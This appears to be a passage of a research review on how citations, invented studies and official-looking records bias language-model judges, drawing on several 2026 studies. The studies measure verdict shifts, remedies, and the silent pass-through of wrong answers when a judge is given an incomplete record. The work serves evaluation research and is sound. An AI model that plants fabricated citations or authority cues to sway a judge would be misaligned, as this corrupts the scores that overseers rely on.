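The second remedy was self-critique after the verdict. The judge received its own choice and a definition of authority bias, and wrote an analysis of whether the choice showed that bias. It was then given the analysis and decided again. The third remedy followed the same steps, except that RBD-8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in judges' verdicts, wrote the analysis.

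| Judge | No remedy | Warning beforehand | Self-critique | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges, though with gpt-oss it beat self-critique by only two pairs. It also needs the least computation, because it requires no extra calls to the model. The outside critic came last, but it had been trained on four other biases and not on authority bias. Yin and colleagues expect that a version trained on authority bias would do better.

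The difference between the warning and self-critique is clearest in Claude's errors. Without a remedy, Claude misjudged 106 of the 500 pairs. Self-critique corrected 28 of these errors and introduced no new ones. The warning corrected 62, but it must also have introduced three, because Claude judged 453 pairs (90.6%) correctly with the warning (394 + 62 − 3 = 453). The difference between 62 corrections and three new errors is far too large to be due to chance.

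Yin and colleagues attribute the low repair rate to the critic being asked whether the verdict showed bias. That question is about the judge's motive, while an operator mostly wants to know whether the verdict is right. In the Wakefield case, Claude recognised in its critique that the research was fraudulent and that no link had been confirmed. But it reasoned that the judge had probably chosen the cited answer for relevance, because that answer addressed the question more directly. It reported no bias, and the wrong verdict stood. Yin and colleagues call this the typical failure but don't give a count.

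Two details of the procedure made this outcome more likely. The first verdict came without an explanation, so the critic had to guess the reason. The instructions also told the critic to find bias only on clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, and a critic can almost always think of an innocent reason for preferring an answer. A critic that had to say which answer was true might have corrected more of the errors, but Yin and colleagues didn't test one.

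The researchers tested whether the critic was biased toward its own verdict. Claude's accuracy after the critique was 83.4% when they told it that the verdict came from a different model, and 83.8% when they described the verdict as Claude's own. Bias toward its own verdict therefore doesn't explain the missed repairs.

They also tried a critique that asked about "any systematic bias" without naming one, which raised Claude's accuracy on the authority pairs only from 78.8% to 80.8%. Another critique, which defined all seven biases in their study, reached 84.4%, the same as the critique that named authority bias alone. They conclude that a general critique is nearly as good as a specific one. That holds for several of the other biases, but for citations the critique seems to need to mention authority bias.

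### Citations on equally good answers

The other way to test how citations affect a judge's preference is to give it two equally good answers and let it declare a tie. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, did this with 200 pairs based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one source. Both answers in each pair gave the same evidence and conclusion, but one also had a citation block that repeated the source sentences with titles and markers. The citations used real source text, so the experiment tests the effect of displaying sources, not of fabricating them.

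GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons and called the rest ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. All three chose the plain answer less than 1% of the time. Results were similar on 200 pairs of financial questions. In 1,000 more natural pairs, where the answers also differed a little in wording, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer more often (93.5%), but Claude and DeepSeek chose it less often (22.8% and 24.6%).

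Extra length doesn't explain this preference. When Zhao and colleagues padded an answer with filler instead of citations, every judge picked the shorter answer more than 90% of the time.

Part of this preference may be legitimate, because the basic instruction was to choose the better answer overall, and a reader who wants to check an answer has some reason to prefer the one that names its sources. It can still distort comparisons between systems. Zhao and colleagues set up a small tournament that included two systems giving the same full answers, one with citations and one without. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and a tie counted as half a win, the cited system scored 98.2% and the uncited one 66.6%. When the judge saw the answers without the source display, the two systems scored 83.2% and 83.0%.

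Citations influenced the same judges much less when the plain answer was visibly better. In 100 further pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of these. When given no warning, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the plain answer every time, and DeepSeek did so in 99.5% of comparisons.

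That seems to conflict with Claude Opus 4.6 getting a fifth of Yin and colleagues' pairs wrong. The models are different, but the tasks also differ in what the judge needs to know. In the HotpotQA pairs, the judge could find the missing step by comparing the two answers. In the TruthfulQA pairs, nothing in the text shows that a phone survives overcharging, so the judge had to weigh its own knowledge against a confident reference. A plausible explanation is that citations have the most influence when the judge can't tell from the answers alone which is better. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how visible the error is while keeping the citations the same.

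The preference could do more lasting harm in reward models, which score answers during training. Many of them score each answer without seeing the other, which removes one ambiguity of pairwise tests. If adding a citation to one answer changes the winner, that answer's score must have risen, because the other's can't have changed. Zhou and colleagues included seven scoring models of this kind alongside eleven judges that write out their verdicts. *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in reward models, uses the authority pairs from Zhou and colleagues as one of its tests. Naboulsi instead uses a preference model trained only on the surface features of citations.

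### The price of a warning

In Yin and colleagues' test, the cited answer was wrong in all 500 pairs, so a judge could have scored 100% by always choosing the uncited one. The warning may have succeeded because it helped the judges weigh the facts, or because it made them somewhat more likely to choose the uncited answer regardless of the facts.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 pairs in which only the wrong answer has a citation and 100 in which only the correct answer has one. Without a warning, it gets 79 of the first group right and 97 of the second. With a warning, it gets 91 and 85. The total is 176 both times, so the warning hasn't made the judge more accurate overall, but a test limited to the first group would show a gain of 12 points. Yin and colleagues have no pairs like the second group, so their figures can't show how the warning affects the judging of correct answers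 with good citations.

Zhao and colleagues did include such pairs, some with a correct cited answer and a wrong plain one, and others with the reverse. They report that the three commercial judges mostly stayed accurate on both kinds under stricter instructions, though the full breakdown is in a supplement. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge could catch the error in their example of a wrong answer without knowing anything about the subject. The evidence in that answer shows that two film-makers were both American, but the conclusion is that they did not share a nationality.

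The drawback appeared when the answers differed more subtly. Zhao and colleagues tested the judges on the pairs in which the cited answer lacked a step, using five versions of the instructions that ranged from no warning to a very strict one. The table shows how often each judge chose the more complete, uncited answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
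|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish by themselves | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Correctness first, then completeness of support | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| Tie if both final answers are correct and the same | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The collapse in the last row is not surprising, since that instruction told the judge to disregard missing steps. The fourth row is more worrying because Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons, even though it was allowed to use completeness as a tiebreaker. Yin and colleagues' judges had to name a winner, so their test could not have detected this kind of loss.

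The mildest warning seems to offer the best trade-off. Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 nearly equal pairs in which the cited answer was slightly vaguer. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The mildest warning reduced all three rates to zero, and the judges lost at most three points on the pairs with a missing step. Stronger wording could not improve on zero for the near-equal pairs, and it made the judges worse at telling the other answers apart. Yin and colleagues' warning, which told the judge to ignore references, is closer to the one in the third row of the table. A milder version might do as well on their pairs, but they tested only one wording.

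Another option is to remove the citations before the comparison. Zhao and colleagues had the judge first convert both answers into a fixed record of claims, reasoning steps and missing support, with the source names left out, and then compare the records. The judges chose the more complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons and never chose the cited one. This cost between five and six times as much as a single call. Because the first step also notes what support is missing, it may already do much of the judging, and Zhao and colleagues say their results can't separate the effects of the two steps. An operator who wants the judge to reward good sourcing can't use this method on its own, because it discards the references.

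Training a judge to resist citations carries the same risk as a one-sided test. Zhou and colleagues trained their judges on pairs in which the rejected answer was written to show the bias. If the rejected answer always has the citation, a judge can lower its error rate by learning to reject cited answers. Zhou and colleagues report that their judges kept most of their general ability after training, which makes an extreme form of this behavior unlikely.

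## When the judge rules on a single claim

When a model judges one claim at a time, a fabricated citation often makes it reject more claims, including true ones. The largest source of evidence is AuthorityBench, a benchmark in which Khurana and colleagues vary whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation is real. In three of their seven models, fabricated citations raised errors on true claims and lowered them on false ones, as we would expect if the models had become stricter. Three other models made more errors on both. Neither pattern is what we would expect if models simply trusted citations, as most of the pairwise experiments suggest they do.

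### How AuthorityBench works

The 110,282 claims come from four public datasets. About 30,000 concern law, 30,000 medicine, 27,000 science and 23,000 general knowledge. Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, for a total of 220,564 prompts. An uncited version provides the baseline. Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini) judged the whole set. Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 judged a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts.

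The models wrote responses, and another model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each one as hallucinated or not, with access to the correct answer and details of the source. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 1,500 responses, and Khurana and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for this check. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

AuthorityBench therefore measures errors in a model's response to a claim, which is similar to judging the claim but not the same task. A response can accept a true claim and then invent a detail about the study, or agree with the claim but object that the study doesn't exist. Qwen had to give every such response one of two labels. Khurana and colleagues treat an error on a true claim as the denial of a correct fact. The calculations below do the same, and also treat an error on a false claim as acceptance of that claim.

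Qwen may also have penalised responses that repeated a fabricated reference, even when the fact was right. This can't fully explain the errors on true claims, because real citations also raised them in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Such a penalty would also have raised errors on false claims, but three models made fewer of those.

### Errors on true and false claims

The table shows the share of responses that Qwen labelled as hallucinated. The last column shows how that share changed when a fabricated citation was added to a false claim.

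| Model | True, uncited | True, fabricated citation | False, uncited | Change on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Down 13.9 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Down 6.5 to 13.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Down 6.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | Up, by at most 4.6 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | Up, by at most 4.6 points |
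| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | Up, by at most 4.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | Close to zero |

Fabricated citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by between 3.2 points (DeepSeek) and 22.3 points (Llama). For the three small open models, the reported increases differ from the table by up to a point, apparently because they use baselines from the full dataset. Larger models were not reliably less affected, as GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the most affected, while Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, hardly changed.

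Claude Haiku 4.5's figures can be converted into d' (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold). Without citations, Haiku accepted 67.9% of true claims and 17.0% of false ones. Since z(0.679) is 0.46 and z(0.170) is −0.95, d' is 1.42 and c is 0.25, so Haiku was already fairly strict. With fabricated citations, it accepted 52.9% of true claims. Its error rate on false claims fell by 6.5 points, to about 10.5% if the drop is measured from the 17.0% baseline. On that assumption, d' falls to 1.33 and c rises to 0.59.

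The citation made Haiku much more inclined to reject claims, which is the opposite of lower scrutiny if that means accepting claims more readily. Its ability to tell true claims from false ones barely changed. If its threshold went back to 0.25, it would accept about 66% of true claims and 18% of false ones, nearly the same as without citations.

These results depend on the baseline, however. Khurana and colleagues measure some changes from the baseline for the relevant type of claim and others from the overall baseline, which is 24.7% for Haiku. If they measured this drop from the overall baseline, Haiku's error rate on cited false claims would be 18.1%, and c would still rise, to 0.42, but d' would fall to 0.98. They more likely used the false-claim baseline, because they say the citation reduced errors on false claims, and 18.1% would be a slight increase.

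| Model and condition | True accepted | False accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, uncited | 67.9% | 17.0% | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated citation | 52.9% | 10.5% | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncited | 79.2% | 39.9% | 1.07 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated citation | 56.2% | 26.0% | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Llama went from lenient to strict and also became worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its figures are approximate because the drop on false claims comes from the full dataset and the other rates come from the smaller sample. Gemma 4 31B mainly became worse at telling true claims from false ones. It accepted fewer true claims and more false ones, and its d' fell from 2.36 to between 1.75 and 1.96, depending on how much of the 4.6-point maximum applies to it.

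### Two claims that need correcting

Khurana and colleagues state that every model does worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but their own figures contradict this for two of the seven models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of those claims and 42.2% of uncited false claims, while DeepSeek made errors on 16.3% and 19.4%, respectively. Their table is consistent with the narrower finding that a fabricated citation makes true claims harder for every model to judge.

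They also conclude that any citation, real or fabricated, raises errors on average. Haiku's average error rate would be about 29% with fabricated citations, up from 25% without any. But errors rise sharply on true claims and fall on false ones, so an operator mainly concerned with keeping false claims out might welcome such a judge.

The finding about real citations is weak evidence of how models respond to good sourcing. In the general-knowledge set, the "real" citations borrow their details from other fields, as described earlier. In the other sets, the works exist, but Khurana and colleagues took half of all citations from a different field than the claim, so a real medical article could be attached to a claim about law. Most of these citations are irrelevant. A model that became doubtful about a claim after seeing one may not have been reacting to citations in general, and AuthorityBench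 can't show how it would respond to a study that supports the claim.

### Placement, field and prestige

The citation's position in the sentence changed error rates by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Opening with the source ("According to...") led to the most errors overall and ranked first or second for errors in five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year led to the fewest errors in six models, sometimes fewer than with no citation. Footnotes had no consistent effect. They slightly reduced errors in Gemma 3 4B but raised them by 5.5 points in Phi-4 Mini.

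One possible reason is that an opening attribution changes what the sentence claims. "Barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights (Smith, 2015)" is mainly about owls. "According to Smith (2015), barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights" is also about what Smith wrote. If Smith didn't write that, there is some reason for a model to reject the sentence even though the claim about owls is true. Khurana and colleagues don't test this explanation, but an operator can guard against the problem by asking the judge about the claim and the attribution separately.

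The field of the claim mattered even more. On true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations, 78% of Llama's responses were wrong, as were 77% of Haiku's and 69% of GPT 5.4 mini's. These claims are short statements based on Wikipedia, and capable models seem unlikely to deny three-quarters of them. Perhaps the responses disputed the reference and Qwen counted that as an error, though the published rates can't confirm this. If so, the rise in Haiku's c partly reflects doubts about sources rather than facts.

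Legal claims were the most resistant. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of them when the citation was also legal, and on 36% when it came from another field. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive form of legal citations makes models require more evidence. A simpler explanation is that a medical or scientific reference looks out of place beside a court's ruling. The mismatch cannot explain Haiku's results, because the field of the citation changed its error rate by less than one percentage point.

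The prestige of the journal had no systematic effect on error rates. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers. Error rates differed across the tiers by 0.5 to 3.7 points, but didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. Authors' surnames and the year of publication also made little difference. But an error rate that combines true and false claims could hide an effect on the threshold for accepting a claim. If a famous journal made a model accept more claims of both kinds, errors would fall on true claims and rise on false ones, and the total might not change. The published prestige results don't give separate acceptance rates for true and false claims, so they don't rule this out.

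### FalseCite and the limits of using only false claims

An earlier benchmark, FalseCite, suggests that models accept claims more readily when citations are attached. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 82,000 false claims on science and general knowledge. They added openings such as "A study by Stanford University shows that", choosing the source either at random or to match the topic. These openings name a real institution or publication but no specific work. GPT-4.1 then labelled the models' responses.

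| Model | No citation | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The increase for GPT-4o-mini is large. In one published example, the model corrected the statement that a Canadian film-maker created Darth Vader when it had no citation. When the same statement cited the Associated Press, the model called George Lucas Canadian and described supposed research by the agency's analysts on his role in developing the character.

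That is clearly a failure, but it may not be a failure of judgment. In the published examples, the prompt contains only the statement, with no request to check it, so a model might treat an attributed sentence as text to expand on. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 was right on only 75.2% of a standard hallucination test, and it tended to mark a response as hallucinated when the source was implausible. This could explain why random sources appear more harmful than matching ones. One response that Mao and colleagues present as a hallucination corrects the false claim, saying that water falling from the sky is precipitation, not erosion. Its apparent error was treating the invented attribution as real. The error rates may therefore include some responses that rejected the claim.

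Because FalseCite includes no true claims, it also can't distinguish leniency from a weaker ability to tell true claims from false ones. It also could not have revealed the main problem AuthorityBench found, which is that models rejected true claims.

### When the judge has no knowledge to go on

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a task much closer to an ordinary single-claim verdict, in which judges had to answer True or False. Each claim appeared either alone or with short news reports from invented outlets. When reports were attached, the judge saw sources making the claim, not just references to them.

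Some claims were about invented people, so the judges could not have known whether they were true. Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the false claims. With one report, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6%, phi4 21%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. In signal detection terms, a report lowered the judges' threshold for accepting a claim, but discrimination stayed close to zero because nothing in the prompt distinguished the true claims from the false ones.

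Reports had less effect when the claim contradicted the judge's prior knowledge. Even with three identical reports, phi4 accepted 24% of these false claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, though each accepted only 6% or 7% without a report. This resistance also had a drawback, because the judges rejected most of the genuine updates to known facts in the same set.

The answer options also mattered. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "Unsure", it accepted only 11% of the false claims that came with one report and was unsure about the other 89%. Most of its 64% acceptance rate in the True-or-False version therefore came from forcing it to choose. But adding the option raised phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 33%. Operators who can send doubtful claims to a person have good reason to include "Unsure", but should measure its effect on their own judge.

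### Why single claims and pairs seem to disagree

Metales and colleagues found that adding a source made their judges accept more single claims. This doesn't fit the idea that citations make judges trusting in pairwise comparisons and suspicious in single-claim verdicts. A recent repeat of CALM, the pairwise test that Ye and colleagues ran in 2024, doesn't fit it either.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave CALM's answer pairs to two of CALM's original judges and five newer ones. They generated new citations because most of those in CALM's released file belonged to other questions. They added citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's share of verdicts after they added an invented citation to it.

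| Judge | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the cited answer. GPT-4o's gap between consistency and robustness was 14 points in CALM and is 12 here, and the new figures show that its judgements mostly shifted away from the cited answer.

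The effect of a citation depended on which answer had it. The median accuracy of the five newer judges was 67% without citations. It rose to 89% when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 31% when the better answer did. A test with citations only on worse answers would have overstated how reliable these judges are.

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. The older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, trusted claims more when citations were attached, while the newer GPT 5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol became more suspicious. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also recent, and in the previous section Opus chose a wrong answer with invented studies in about a fifth of the pairs, and GPT-5.5 usually preferred the cited one of two equally good answers.

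The material the experimenters attached may matter more. Zhao and colleagues displayed real source sentences relevant to the question, which a reader could use. Yin and colleagues worked invented studies into factual answers written in scholarly prose. CALM's method adds a reference in brackets to the end of any answer, including role-play and code. In one of the new examples, a question about the life cycle of a bird gets an answer followed by an invented Nelson Mandela quotation about birds leaving the nest. A judge has good reason to mark that down. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could show whether the newer judges were wrong to penalise the invented ones. AuthorityBench is closer to CALM in this respect, because it fills fixed templates with names and journals that often have nothing to do with the claim.

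The direction of the effect probably also depends on whether the judge has the knowledge to assess the claim without the source. If it does, a strange reference should do little to change its verdict and may count against the claim. If it doesn't, as with the invented people, the source is the main evidence available. This can't account for everything, since AuthorityBench's largest effects were on general-knowledge claims, which should have been easy for the models.

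Having to explain the verdict is a less likely cause. The judges in the repeat of CALM wrote a short explanation before choosing, which might have helped them notice a fabrication, while Yin and colleagues' judges did not. But Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without an explanation, and all eight moved away from the cited answers too.

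A judge that trusts a source can also become stricter, if the source is critical. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect the result of a database migration. It confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but failed the run after reading a false "expert" assessment. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 from a judge that had not seen the assessment. This is a single example, and the cue was an opinion about the verdict, not a citation. In AuthorityBench, the source always supports the claim, so a model that rejects more claims when they are cited is going against the source.

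None of these experiments tested the same model on the same claims both singly and in pairs with the citation wording unchanged. The closest comparison is within Google's Gemma family. Gemma 4 26B had the lowest accuracy of the three judges in the pairwise test by Yin and colleagues, and Gemma 4 31B made more errors on false claims with fabricated citations in AuthorityBench. Results for Anthropic's models were less consistent, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose false answers with invented studies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently rejected more false claims when they had citations. The two Claude models differ in size and faced different tasks, so an operator can't predict from either result how another Claude model will behave as a judge.

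## When the judge is handed a record and could read the text

In most of the experiments so far, the judge had only a reference and its own memory, so it had little to check. Shah and colleagues gave four judges the texts they needed to spot a bad citation, then added one line from an official-looking record that was sometimes wrong. When they could see the record, all four judges caught fewer of the bad citations it had missed, and they usually let these pass without comment.

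### An outdated standard

The citations are to RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards and advice. RFC 6312, on moving mobile networks to the IPv6 addressing system, came out in July 2011. A month later, RFC 6342 replaced it under the same title. One test question asks which document covers this topic as of 1 October 2026, and the answer wrongly cites RFC 6312.

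The judge sees the title, date and abstract of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence from the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judge has to infer the replacement, which is fairly easy here because the two abstracts are identical. In some versions, the judge also sees a line headed "amendment record lookup" with the status of RFC 6312 on that date. If the record has no entry for the replacement, the line reads "in force".

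The test uses 48 replaced documents. For each, it includes one wrong answer like this one and two correct answers, one citing the new document and one citing the old document for a date before it was replaced. Shah and colleagues also matched each replacement with a decoy, a correct answer citing an RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced. The decoys show whether a judge objects whenever there is a newer document on the same subject.

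### Counting only the right reason

The judge gets credit for catching a citation to a superseded document only if it names that document and chooses "superseded" from a list of reasons that also includes "content error" and "unsupported".

When the judges had both texts, this rule hardly changed the results on wrong answers but greatly changed those on correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B to 19 each, and GPT-5.5 to 10. Only one of these 70 objections was about whether the document was in force. Counting every objection would have made three of the judges appear to wrongly reject about two in five up-to-date citations. Shah and colleagues suspect that the question format provoked the objections, since the question names the old document's title and the answer cites a different number.

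The rule also matters when the judge has less information. In a pilot that gave Gemini only the citation, it objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

A judge can give the right reason without having worked out the replacement carefully. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new documents have nearly identical titles. With both texts and no record, GPT-5.5 caught all 33 of these and Gemma caught 29. Of the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 and Gemma only 2. Every decoy that a judge flagged also had a nearly identical title. The judges may therefore have treated resemblance as a sign of replacement. That works well for RFCs, but a contract amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes.

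### A record with half its entries missing

With a correct record, Gemma caught 47 of the 48 wrong answers and the other judges caught all 48. The judges had caught between 31 and 46 from the texts alone. The record also reduced false alarms on the decoys, from nine to four for Claude, from eight to zero for GPT-5.5, and from six to zero for both Gemini and Gemma. A simple program that looked up each citation in the record would have done at least as well, so an operator learns little about a judge by testing it with a correct record.

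Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 of the 48 entries at random. A lookup would miss the 24 wrong answers affected, but the judges still had both texts. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught. The last four columns use the same incomplete record, presented in different ways.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed as an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
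|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The "in force" line made every judge miss some wrong answers that it caught without the line, and it led to no new catches. With the line, the four judges missed 77 wrong answers in total, and in 75 of those cases the reply contained no objection.

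The same thing happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a second random set of 24 entries, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

The difficulty of inferring the replacement does not fully explain why the judges missed these answers. In two of the 24 cases, the newer document's title makes the replacement obvious, as with RFC 7142, "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini caught both errors when it judged from the texts, but passed both answers when the record line read "in force".

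The line also did not have to be false to reduce catches. Changing it to "No replacement recorded", which accurately describes a missing entry, restored few catches, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Three of the judges improved much more when the line was labeled an unverified note from an automated tagger, or when a warning said that the record omitted some replacements. The improvement was significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered 7 of the 8 catches it had lost, too few to be significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13.

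### What the warning cost

Both the judge's catches of wrong answers and its false alarms on decoys rose again. The next table covers all 48 wrong answers and 48 decoys, and each cell gives catches, then false alarms.

| Judge | Texts only | Half the entries missing, "in force" | Same record with a warning | Correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 / 6 | 25 / 0 | 46 / 6 | 48 / 0 |
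| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 8 | 33 / 0 | 47 / 8 | 48 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 9 | 33 / 4 | 41 / 7 | 48 / 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 / 6 | 23 / 0 | 29 / 1 | 47 / 0 |

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude did slightly better with the incomplete record and a warning than with no record. They caught a few more wrong answers, because the surviving entries still helped, without raising more false alarms.

Without a warning, whether the record is worth including depends on how much of it is missing. If a judge catches a share *t* of wrong answers from the texts alone, *k* when the record has the entry and *g* when it does not, the record starts to reduce total catches once the missing share exceeds

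(*k* − *t*) / (*k* − *g*).

On these counts, that point is about 7% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini, 33% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. An incomplete record does the most harm to the judges that read the texts best. The calculation leaves out the false alarms that the record prevents, and it is based on small counts.

### Was it wrong to trust the record?

The judges had no reason to suspect the record until they saw a warning. Suppose the two texts imply a 90% chance of a replacement, or odds of 9 to 1. If the judge assumes the record omits 1 replacement in 100, an "in force" line divides those odds by 100, and the probability falls to about 8%. If the judge knows the record omits half the replacements, the line only halves the odds, and the probability is still about 82%.

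Shah and colleagues think the return of the false alarms suggests that the judges stopped relying on the record and went back to the texts instead of weighing the two. But after the warning, a judge that weighed both could no longer tell a correct "in force" line from a missing entry, so it would also flag more decoys, which makes their interpretation less certain.

The judges' silence about the conflict is harder to defend, because a judge can follow the record and still mention that a newer document has the same title. To test whether the reply format was responsible, Shah and colleagues added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini could apparently detect many of the conflicts it had not reported. But the new option is a hint that the record could be wrong, so Gemini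 may not have detected them the first time.

### From records to citations

The experiment covers one collection of documents and 36 different missing entries, and most judges saw each prompt only once. In the pilot, which deleted a different set of entries, Claude caught 11 from the texts and still caught 10 of those when handed the record. The drop within each judge is convincing, but comparisons between judges are not. The judges also saw only abstracts.

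The record line comes from the operator's own system, while the writer of the answer chooses an ordinary citation and has an interest in looking well supported, so a judge has more reason to trust the operator. Every wrong answer in this test also had a citation, with a number, title and date, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 still caught most of them using the texts. This suggests that a citation alone doesn't stop a capable judge from using the evidence it is given, though the test has no uncited answers for comparison.

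The result applies more directly to systems that run an automatic check on each citation and pass the result to the judge. A line confirming that the cited article exists could make the judge less likely to check whether the article supports the claim. Nobody has tested this with Shah and colleagues' method, or moved their "in force" line into the answer itself to see whether judges rely on it less when it comes from the writer.

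### Judges that override a reference answer

Judges sometimes fail to follow information that they are supposed to follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether an answer agreed with a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became "Bing Russell", so the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

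The table shows results for four of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with each reference swapped for a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Accepted the answer matching the wrong reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% |
| A judge that always followed the reference | 100% | 0% |

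Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference and rely on their own knowledge. That describes Qwen-2.5-72B fairly well, but GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most of both, as if either were enough. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and a larger Qwen reasoning model also did much better than most of the others. Among models that don't reason before answering, larger ones were not reliably better.

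Conflict with the judge's own knowledge does seem to cause the drop in accuracy. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched a mistake the judge already made. It was also small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Plausible wrong references lowered accuracy less than random ones. On NQ-Open, a general-knowledge set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points with random references and by 13 with plausible ones. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop with random references to 23 points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered accuracy further on SciQ when the references were random, but helped when they were plausible.

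Rejecting Bing Russell may not be a failure. An operator who wants to know whether answers are true might want a judge that detects an absurd answer key. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job here is to apply the reference, and that references can differ from a model's memory for good reasons, such as a recent change in the facts.

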